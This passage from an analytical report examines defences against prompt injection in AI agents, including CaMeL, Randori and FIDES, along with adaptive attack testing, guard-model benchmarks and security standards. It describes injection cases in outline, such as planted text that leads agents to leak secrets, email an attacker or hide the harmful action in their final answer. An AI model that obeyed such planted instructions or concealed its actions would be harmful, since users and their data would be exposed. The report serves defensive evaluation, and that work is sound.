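The dual-LLM pattern covers the first three steps, but the email could contain an injection that makes the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The labels and the policy check are meant to catch this.

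In the attack from the start of this report, the employee asked only for a summary of recent mail. CaMeL's planner would write a program that searches the mail, has the second model summarise it and displays the result. The outsider's text could corrupt the summary, but it could not add a search of the company's files or a call to the send tool.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's branches the program takes, but it cannot create a new branch. The policies determine whether data can leave through a call in the plan, such as a reply to a client. The CaMeL paper lists the need to write and maintain these policies among the system's limitations.

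The guarantee has other limits. Some tasks, such as paying the bill described in a file, require the agent to act on untrusted text. If an attacker has replaced the file, no rule about where data came from can distinguish the forged bill from a real one. A badly designed plan can also give control back to the attacker. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a task that told it to follow a file's instructions precisely. In two runs with the policies off, the planner wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file requested, and the attacks succeeded.

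Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks labels. For example, if a program changes a value only when an account balance is high, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is low. CaMeL labels the value as secret only when the program changes it, so the unchanged value can leak this information. They fixed such problems in their own system, Randori, by building it on a language whose security properties they verified with a computer-checked proof; CaMeL has no comparable proof.

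Agents can also create a weakness when they pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and planted an injection in its database. One agent retrieved the text, and a coordinating agent included it in a request to a third agent that sent messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added an email to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. In their multi-agent tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no protection, 0.2 per cent with ordinary CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with the fix.

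### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL's security measures reduce its utility. Researchers have measured this loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office-style tasks with and without injected attacks. Garby and colleagues ran its 16 banking tasks three times for each system, for a total of 48 runs per system. They tested CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. The agent still has some defence with the checks off, because CaMeL's two models remain separated.

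With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. The table shows the results for CaMeL and Randori with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, so its totals are smaller.

| System | Harmless runs completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |
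| Randori, no exceptions | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, planned exceptions | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 0 of 432 |

Before the agent reads a piece of untrusted data, Randori's planner can make an exception and mark it as acceptable to act on. These exceptions help with tasks such as paying a bill from a file, but they also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded against Randori, both in runs with GPT-5.2.

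Most of CaMeL's security on this benchmark came from planning before reading. With both language models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded when the policy checks were off and none of 588 when they were on. The checks stopped less than 1 per cent of the attacks while roughly halving the number of tasks completed. A company might reasonably choose to separate the models without using the strictest policies. However, the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and an adaptive attacker would concentrate on the few cases that only the policies block.

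Other measurements also show a substantial loss. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and let through none of 629 attacks. SecureClaw, a looser design, completed 59 of the tasks. Its developers had to adapt CaMeL to compare it with their own product, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. Garby and colleagues cite similar results for TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 tasks in a workplace messaging test without policies and 8 with them. TypeGuard's developers attribute the drop to tasks that "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

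The loss is smaller in some designs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using limits enforced outside the model and simulated human approval for some actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that the loss from their version of CaMeL tended to shrink as models became more capable, presumably because better models write better plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the approach to agents that operate desktop software, also found that planner quality mattered most for utility. It describes AgentDojo's tasks as much easier than real computer use, with plans that average only 4.9 tool calls. The benchmark may therefore understate how much restrictions would reduce the utility of an agent doing longer, less predictable work.

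### What agent frameworks offer

Developers usually build an agent on a framework, which supplies the loop of prompts and tool calls, or use a finished agent such as Claude Code. If the framework does not support labels and policies, each developer has to add them.

Microsoft released such support in May 2026, when it added a version of FIDES to its Agent Framework. FIDES, a design by Salem, Tople and colleagues (2025), labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality. In an example from Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), an agent reads a hostile bug report, opens a file of secrets and tries to post them in a public comment. The framework blocks the comment because the agent has read private data. By default, the framework also hides untrusted text from the main model and passes it to a second model that has no tools.

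The table lists what several products offered in 2026, according to Microsoft, Willison and SC Media.

| Product | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Labels, policy checks and a model without tools | Experimental, optional, Python only |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | Labels and policy checks for some GitHub tools | Experimental, optional |
| GitHub's connector for outside agents | Labels on the data it returns | Optional |
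| Claude Code | Sandbox for files and network | Optional |
| Claude Code | Auto mode | Default on most plans from August |
| OpenClaw, an open-source agent | Separate container for each session's tool calls | Optional |

A sponsored SC Media article from the security company Sophos claims that no mainstream agent had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Gemini CLI. It adds that no CaMeL implementation was ready for production. Microsoft's release weakens the claim about adoption because its framework supports the dual-LLM pattern, but the feature is experimental and still some way from a product that a bank would rely on.

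Even with Microsoft's software, a developer who connects a new set of tools through its experimental gateway has to describe each tool's output, write a function that assigns labels, and write or choose a policy. If the developer forgets to label a tool, Microsoft's announcement says that the framework treats the tool's output as trusted, but its documentation gives untrusted as the default. If the announcement is right, a developer who forgets to label the tool that reads incoming mail has no protection against injections in that mail.

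### Is immature tooling the bottleneck?

People who blame immature tooling argue that existing designs would prevent much of the harm, and that many more companies would adopt them if someone supplied the ready-to-use versions that builders now lack. For tooling to be the main limit, supplying those versions would also have to reduce harm more than spending the same money on detectors, standards or staff.

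CaMeL is one of several designs that keep the planner away from untrusted data. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) lists others, including DRIFT, ACE and PFI. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite tests on AgentDojo in which CaMeL was substantially more secure than marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after that text. Benchmarks cannot measure how much real harm the designs would prevent, but the guarantee against new tool calls does not depend on which attacks a benchmark includes.

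Whether builders lack usable versions depends on the guardrail. The evidence supports the tooling explanation for labels and the separation of models, since the first implementation in a major framework is recent, experimental and laborious to configure. Simpler guardrails, such as access rights and policy engines, are already available, and withholding the send tool takes little more than a configuration change. If companies leave these out, they may not know about them, may have no incentive to use them, or may not want to give up the capabilities they restrict.

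The main rival explanation is that customers reject guardrails that make the system less useful, in which case they still wouldn't use a better-packaged one. SC Media reports that pilot projects have failed because restrictions left the agents ineffective, but it gives no figures. In Claude Code, a more concrete example, Anthropic made a classifier the default and kept the sandbox optional. This suggests that Anthropic expected users to prefer a guardrail that interrupts them less, although it also had test results that favoured the classifier.

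Customers may also see less need for restrictions as models become more resistant to injection. In a public challenge Willison describes, people made about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. He still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed. Given the challenge result, a manager may prefer to accept that risk rather than use a guardrail that halves the number of completed tasks.

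Lost utility is partly a problem of immature tooling, however. In the tests with MiMo-v2.5, CaMeL's policy checks reduced the number of completed runs by 16. Randori, with its own checks on and no exceptions, completed 8 more runs than CaMeL with checks on. Planned exceptions added another 5. Better engineering might therefore recover much of the loss, some of it without weakening the rules. These differences are only suggestive, because they come from 16 tasks, the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, and the two systems differ in more than their policies.

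Even the best tools will not remove all of the loss. An assistant that must answer strangers' questions from private files without supervision has to send information from those files to strangers, which is also what an attacker wants. Its owner can limit which files it reads or whom it answers, or have someone check its replies, but each of these takes away part of what the owner wanted from it.

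Immature tooling is a plausible bottleneck for agents that need to combine outside text, private data and action in ways a good policy could permit, such as replying to a known client from a project's own files. Microsoft's release allows a partial test of this, because it reduces the work of adding labels and policies for developers who already use its framework. The framework also has a mode that records labels without blocking anything, so a company can estimate how much work it would lose to enforcement. If few companies turn enforcement on, whether they tried this mode first would help explain why. Those that tried it probably decided they would lose too much work, while those that never tried it are limited by something other than the tool.

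## Whether guardrails can be measured

A company deciding between a better filter and tighter permissions needs tests to estimate how much each would reduce its risk. People who think evaluation is the bottleneck argue that most tests in use make guardrails look stronger than they are. If so, a builder who picks the design with the best score may be improving the wrong thing, and a buyer who compares scores may pay for the worse product. Accurate tests would then reduce harm even without new guardrails, because people would choose better among existing ones.

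This argument holds only if tests mislead, builders and buyers act on the misleading results, and they would have something better to choose if they knew the truth.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, the tester runs a prewritten list of attacks against the guardrail and reports the share that succeed. The test takes little effort, can be repeated, and treats every product alike. But the attacks were usually written against a different system, a complaint Schulhoff makes about vendors' tests.

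In an adaptive test, the attacker starts from the finished guardrail and looks for whatever defeats it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper about image classifiers, argues that only the threat model should limit this attacker. The threat model is the tester's statement of what an attacker can know and do. If the developers then change the defence, the old result no longer counts and they need a new attack.

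The paper also recommends a different way of adding up results. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on 100 tasks, and each attack succeeds on 20 of them. Taking the attacks one at a time, the guardrail seems to hold 80 per cent of the time. If the three succeed on different tasks, however, an attacker who uses the right one each time succeeds on 60, and the guardrail holds only 40 per cent of the time. Let *f*(*a*, *x*) be 1 if the guardrail holds when the attacker uses attack *a* on task *x*, and 0 otherwise. The tester should report

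meanₓ minₐ *f*(*a*, *x*), not minₐ meanₓ *f*(*a*, *x*).

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that many tests of language models still use attacks that do not adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), the joint study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues that Schulhoff cites, found that most of the published defences it tested failed against adaptive attackers.

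An early government test shows how large the difference can be. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of agents running Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest attack supplied with the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model using some of the benchmark's office tasks, and tried them on other office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, messaging and banking environments, so they did not depend on a quirk of the office tasks.

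Those percentages describe a model that is now two years old. CAISI has since reported that DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack than leading American ones, and it has helped analyse a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people in the contest made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack normally counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

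How safe a model looks depends on which of the contest's figures one reads:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Harmful behaviours that someone produced at least once | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Success when the organisers reran attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

Opus 4.5 is the more robust of the two on every row, but "one attempt in 200" and "a third of the behaviours" would probably give a manager different impressions. The concealment rule also affects the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but roughly half of those did not count because its answer did not meet the contest's other criteria.

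Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much. But, as in the LLMail-Inject contest, the rates include every contestant's failures, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often than the average.

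### Young's test of ten guard models

Another problem with fixed tests is benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test items or close copies of them. A high score then partly measures memorisation.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this in ten guard models, downloadable judges such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, from developers including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. Young gave each model 1,445 prompts, once each, and counted how often it correctly refused or correctly allowed them. About 1,300 came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary questions. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, 135 that a guard model should refuse and ten that it should allow. Most of the 145 presented a request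 as part of somebody's research or business.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 per cent on public prompts to 33.8 per cent on new ones. Young reports this comparison for nine of the ten models, and all nine did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

Some of these falls come from the mix of prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones, so a model that allows nearly everything will score much better on the public set even if it is no better at recognising the attacks there. Young's totals can be used to estimate how many harmful prompts each model caught, assuming it did equally well on the harmless prompts in both sets.

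| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

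LlamaGuard's 26-point fall almost disappears, because it missed most harmful prompts of both kinds. The falls for the top three remain very large. These estimates are rough, partly because Young's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. But no plausible correction would bring Qwen3Guard's 30 per cent close to 91, and neither would sampling error, which Young puts at about 8 points either way for the new prompts.

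Young infers contamination from this pattern but did not examine the models' training data, and acknowledges that the fall could also come from a difference in style between the two sets of prompts. The public prompts tend to ask for something harmful outright, while the new ones give a respectable reason for the request, which would make them harder to judge even for a model that had seen neither set. Testing the models on new prompts written in the blunt style of the public ones would separate the two explanations. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90 per cent of them, memorisation could not be the main reason for its high score on the public set.

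The labels are also disputable. Young's examples of the new prompts include a customer who wants a late refund because a grandmother has died, and someone asking which household chemicals should never be mixed. Most of the errors in those categories came from models letting prompts through. There is no obvious reason for a guard model trained to block weapons instructions to block a refund request, so some of its "failures" may be disagreements about policy. Two people labelling the new prompts agreed closely, but they were applying the study's policy, not the developers'.

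The way a test is set up can change a guard model's score. Young varied the wording of the instructions that tell a guard model to classify a prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but that of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6 to 69.3 per cent. Two other models answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1 and 13.6 per cent of their responses.

The study gives buyers good evidence that a public score may not hold for a different kind of prompt. It does not measure how often these models would miss real attacks. The new prompts were a fixed list that their author expected to be hard, and nobody revised a prompt after a model refused it.

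### What a low success rate means

Accurate percentages can still mislead people who do not ask how many times an attacker may try. At the 5 per cent bypass rate used earlier, an attacker with 100 independent attempts was almost certain to get through. Even at 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A test in which no attack succeeds leaves a similar doubt. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, 300 attacks in a row would still fail about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 trials without a success put the upper limit on the rate at about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A guardrail would start to resemble a good password if attacks succeeded less than once in a million attempts, but showing this would take about three million trials without a success.

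The bound applies only to the kinds of attack the tester sampled. For example, Trajectory Labs' 720 failed attempts on Claude Code's auto mode give an upper limit of about 0.4 per cent on the success rate, but only for injections. More such trials would have lowered the limit, but they would not have made anyone more likely to find Rehberger's attack, which came through the agent's working environment.

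The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they often are not. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. The average success rate was 57 per cent on one attempt and 80 per cent after 25. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57 per cent chance of success, 25 of them would have succeeded at least once in almost every case. Instead, some tasks were much harder than others and stayed hard when repeated. The same problem applies to the 720 attempts, which covered only 72 scenarios. If an attack that fails once in a scenario always fails there, the test contains only 72 independent results and the limit rises to about 4 per cent.

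The Gray Swan contest shows the same clustering. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 for each of the 37 behaviours. If every attempt had had the same 0.5 per cent chance of success, and contestants had spread their attempts evenly, they would have triggered about 30 of the behaviours, but they triggered 13. An average of 0.5 per cent can therefore include many behaviours that nobody could trigger and a few that a competent attacker could trigger quite often. In that case, a company learns more from finding out which behaviours are easy to trigger than from the average. CAISI also points out that attacks differ in severity, since one successful theft of a user's files matters more than many harmless emails.

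Testing over several turns also raises measured attack success rates, though the reason is not always clear. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios. Between 0 and 1 per cent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. After 15 rounds in which the attacker could read earlier answers and change its approach, between 8.3 and 19.0 per cent had succeeded. The defending model started afresh each round, so repetition could explain part of the increase. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 14 per cent of the time. To measure the effect of adaptation, a tester would need a comparison in which the attacker also gets 15 tries but never sees the answers.

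### What builders learn from attacks

Developers often harden a model by collecting attacks that work and retraining the model on them. They may then treat the size of the collection as a measure of progress. A small experiment described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests that a larger collection doesn't always protect a model better. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective of these hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

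The researchers think the more productive tool mostly repeated a few tricks in different words. Both tools had a check meant to ensure variety, but it measured differences in wording, and one tool's developers had reported that the tool could pass the check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups, which makes chance less likely.

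This is direct evidence that bad measurement leads builders to improve the wrong thing, but it comes from one small model and a deliberately difficult set of tasks. It also applies to training, where a developer controls the measure. Nobody has comparable evidence of how often companies choose a guardrail's design because of a misleading benchmark.

### Buyers and the market for lemons

The best product often doesn't get the highest score, because scores flatter some products more than others, so buyers can't rely on them even for ranking. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against five of them.

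| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro ranks last of the five in the first column but third in the second. Cisco concludes that single-message results do not reliably indicate what an adapting attacker can do. Cisco sells security products that sit outside the model, so it benefits from doubts about models, but the change in ranking does not depend on that interest.

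Adaptive tests do not produce a settled ranking either. Jain and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 about equally robust overall, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60 per cent of the time against Opus and 7 per cent against GPT-5.4. Model rankings agreed weakly across scenarios, at 0.21 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. A buyer therefore needs results for tasks like its own. Many tests of jailbreak guardrails also omit running costs and false positives, as Wang and colleagues point out. A product can therefore do well in them by blocking too much.

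In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. The same reasoning applies to guardrails. Suppose two vendors make the same claims about their filters, but one filter is good and the other is poor. The good filter is worth $100,000 a year to a company and costs its vendor $80,000 a year to provide, mainly because staff must keep looking for new attacks. The poor filter is worth $40,000 a year and costs $20,000.

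If half the filters on sale are good, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value:

0.5 × $100,000 + 0.5 × $40,000 = $70,000.

That is less than the good filter costs to provide. Its vendor must either leave the market or stop doing the expensive work, and once buyers realise this, they will pay no more than $40,000. The good filter is no longer sold, even though it was worth $20,000 a year more to companies than it cost to provide. On these numbers, it stays on the market only if at least two-thirds of the filters on sale are good. A trustworthy test would keep it on sale, because buyers could then pay up to $100,000 for a filter they knew to be good.

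The problem could be worse for security products than for used cars. A driver soon finds out that a car is a lemon, but a company may never learn that its filter missed an attack, especially if the hijacked assistant's answer looks normal. The Gray Swan contest generally required this for an attack to count as successful. A vendor that has only run fixed tests may not know about the failure either. Good vendors would then not know that their products were better, so they wouldn't have that reason to leave the market, but they would also have little reason to spend money on quality that customers couldn't see.

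Some evidence suggests that buyers lack reliable information. SecureIQLab's *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) says that vendors' claims about AI firewalls, products that filter traffic to and from a model, had until then rested on the vendors' own testing. SecureIQLab, a testing company, was announcing its own alternative, so it had a reason to stress the lack of independent tests. Its tests of an older type of product do show that similar claims can conceal large differences in security. SecureIQLab (2026) ran the same attacks against 12 cloud firewalls, which filter ordinary network traffic, and their security scores ranged from 36.3 to 98.5 per cent. Compliance scores averaged 94.3 per cent, so a buyer relying on them would have had little warning that scores against advanced attempts to evade detection averaged 48.7 per cent.

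These firewall results fit the first half of Akerlof's argument, in which buyers cannot see quality. They do not show the second half, in which good products are driven out of the market, since a product that scored 98.5 per cent was still on sale. Large customers may run their own trials, and reputation may keep some good vendors in business.

An independent test also has to be hard enough to distinguish between products. SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* covers 12 services that protect web applications. Nine scored 100 per cent against prompt injection, and the lowest scored 35 per cent. Buyers could use the test to rule out the lowest scorer, but not to rank the top nine. Every product faced the same set of attacks, so a perfect score also doesn't show how a product would do against an attacker who had studied it first.

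### From measurement to protection

The main objection to this is that measuring a weakness does not remove it. Research on image classifiers partly supports the objection. An attacker can make these programs misread a picture by changing it very slightly, and researchers proposed many defences. *Obfuscated Gradients* called for adaptive tests in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 recently published defences, even though the researchers who proposed them had tried to test them adaptively. Those researchers had accepted the right kind of test but still had neither robust defences nor accurate measurements.

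Tramèr and colleagues blamed incomplete attacks, and argued that nobody can automate adaptive testing because each defence needs its own approach. Accurate measurement is therefore a continuing expense. The Gray Swan contest offered $40,000 in prizes and involved hundreds of people, and its organisers plan to repeat it regularly because both attacks and models change. Automated attackers are cheaper, but Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models as with the best one alone. Any successful automated attack reveals a real weakness, but a guardrail that withstands one attacker may still fail against another.

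Better measurement can still help when it changes what people do next. The researchers whose experiment Zorz describes later built PIPETTE, a system that rewards an attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and not just new wordings. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, and attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. One of the hardened models completed 64.95 per cent of harmless tasks, up from 61.86 per cent. The extra training may account for much of the improvement, so the results do not isolate the effect of better measurement.

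A company can also respond to a bad result by relying less on the guardrail that failed. If an honest test of a filter led the company to remove an assistant's send tool or require approval for its use, the test would prevent harm without improving the filter. Access rights and other guardrails that limit actions are also easier to evaluate, because an engineer can often establish what they permit by reading the rules and checking that the software enforces them. It doesn't take 300 trials to confirm that an assistant without a send tool cannot call one, although someone still has to check for other ways data could leave, such as through images in the assistant's answers.

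How much harm better tests would prevent therefore depends on whether owners have safer options left to choose. An owner who already uses the best filter available and has cut permissions as far as the work allows will mostly learn how much risk remains. For companies choosing among products that differ as widely as those 12 firewalls, evaluation could well be the main limit. Publishing independent results that name each vendor would be a way to find out. If companies switched to the products that did well and then suffered fewer successful attacks than similar companies that had not switched, lack of information was holding them back. If hardly anyone switched, the obstacle would lie in how companies buy and run these products.

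## Whether missing standards are the bottleneck

Independent test results help buyers most when every vendor has taken the same test, so somebody has to define that test. Standards bodies do this for many products. A standard is a published, agreed document that sets requirements, interfaces or test methods. People who think missing standards are the bottleneck say that builders leave out good guardrails because they have no agreed description of what to build. They think writing one would prevent more harm than spending the same effort on filters or tools.

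### Four jobs a standard can do

A standard can list the controls that a system needs, such as limits on which files the email assistant can open. It can also make components work together, so that a company can write one rule about outgoing mail and apply it to assistants from two suppliers. It can fix a test method, so that two vendors who both claim to stop 99 per cent of injections have measured the same thing. Buyers, courts and insurers can also refer to it. A contract can require conformity to a numbered document, which is easier to enforce than a promise of "reasonable security".

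One document may serve some of these purposes but not others, so people who disagree about whether AI security has standards may be thinking of different purposes.

### Lists of controls

The most advanced standards are lists of required controls. ETSI published its baseline, TS 104 223, in April 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, it has 13 principles, divided into 72 trackable items, and covers a system's life from design to disposal. Its successor, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has the higher status of a European Standard, so national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

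Under this standard, a company that deploys an AI system must, among other things, keep an inventory of its assets, log what the system and its users do, prepare an incident plan, and test the system before deployment. ETSI also cites ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to have a process for identifying risks and choosing controls, but leaves much of the choice to the company. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, takes a similar approach to managing AI.

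In the United States, NIST is writing overlays that adapt SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, by selecting and modifying controls for particular kinds of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. When NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026, more than a year after the project's concept paper, the page had no draft of either. It had only an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, which covers systems that produce forecasts or scores. The October update mainly changed the project's name, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", as an executive order required.

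None of ETSI's provisions deals specifically with agents, so a builder of an agent has to work out how the general requirements apply. NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the initiative will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agents' security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury lists related consultations with deadlines in March and April 2026, but consultations come well before a standard that a builder could follow.

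### Interfaces between products

Several groups have published specifications for controlling agents, so builders who want a common interface need agreement more than another specification. Agent frameworks differ in where they let outside software check an action before it happens. Microsoft points out that a company therefore has to rewrite the same policy for every framework it uses. A company with 20 rules and five frameworks could have to write 100 rule implementations. With a common interface, it would need only 20 rules and five connectors, for a total of 25 components.

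The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is one attempt to provide such an interface. It defines how agent platforms expose checkpoints and how policies can run at them. OWASP is a community known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Fogel (2026), writing for the security company Pillar, a founding contributor to the standard, dates the first public version to 27 May 2026. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. Its coordinators include staff of another security vendor, Zenity, according to TechIntelPro.

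Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project with the same initials and much the same purpose. It defines eight points at which policies can run, including one just before a tool call. In Microsoft's example, a single policy file stops an email agent from writing to outside addresses, whether the agent runs in Python or Node. The blog Resilient Cyber describes a third specification, AARM, with six core requirements and three extended ones.

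A company gains from a common interface only if its suppliers support the same one, and these specifications are too new for that. Microsoft's example file has the version number 0.3.1-beta. Microsoft says its customers were filling the gap with classifiers, validation and custom checks scattered through their code, which is some evidence of a real shortage. But Microsoft has a product to promote, and its customers may have lacked finished tools rather than an agreed interface. A company that uses a single framework would gain little from either specification's portability.

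### Test methods and legal references

ETSI requires developers and operators to test their systems but specifies no attacks, number of attempts or pass mark. It refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing conformance. It also requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks" without setting a measurable level of resistance. A vendor could cite a fixed test as evidence of compliance, although CAISI's results show that such a test can make an agent look much safer than it is.

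The European draft prEN 18282 is more ambitious. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, lists it as a set of cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. DIN published the draft in May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. DIN says it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves a given security goal. Such criteria could support a common test method, but only if they account for attackers who adapt.

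Buyers can already put ETSI's requirements into contracts. For European regulators, the most important documents will be harmonised standards, which the EU formally recognises as a way to comply with a law. If a company follows one, authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity.

| Job | Position in 2026 | Main gap |
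|---|---|---|
| List required controls | ETSI's European Standard, general management standards | Detailed requirements for agents |
| Make components work together | Three early specifications | One that most suppliers support |
| Fix a test method | Duties to test, and a European draft that promises criteria | An agreed attacker, number of attempts and pass mark |
| Give others something to refer to | ETSI's standard, usable in contracts | A cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, still a draft in mid-2026 |

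### How far late standards delayed the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to apply to stand-alone uses in August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The law firm Cooley gives employment, education and law enforcement as examples of stand-alone uses. In July 2026 the EU moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

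The standards missed their original target, which Adam Leon Smith's newsletter gives as August 2025. In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work, announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). According to the law firm CMS, they cut the number of stages before publication and set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The approval vote on a quality management standard ended in June 2026, but CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed the standard as neither published nor harmonised. CADE Project's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the expected date for several others and reports that the European Commission was drafting guidelines in case those standards missed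 the new deadline too.

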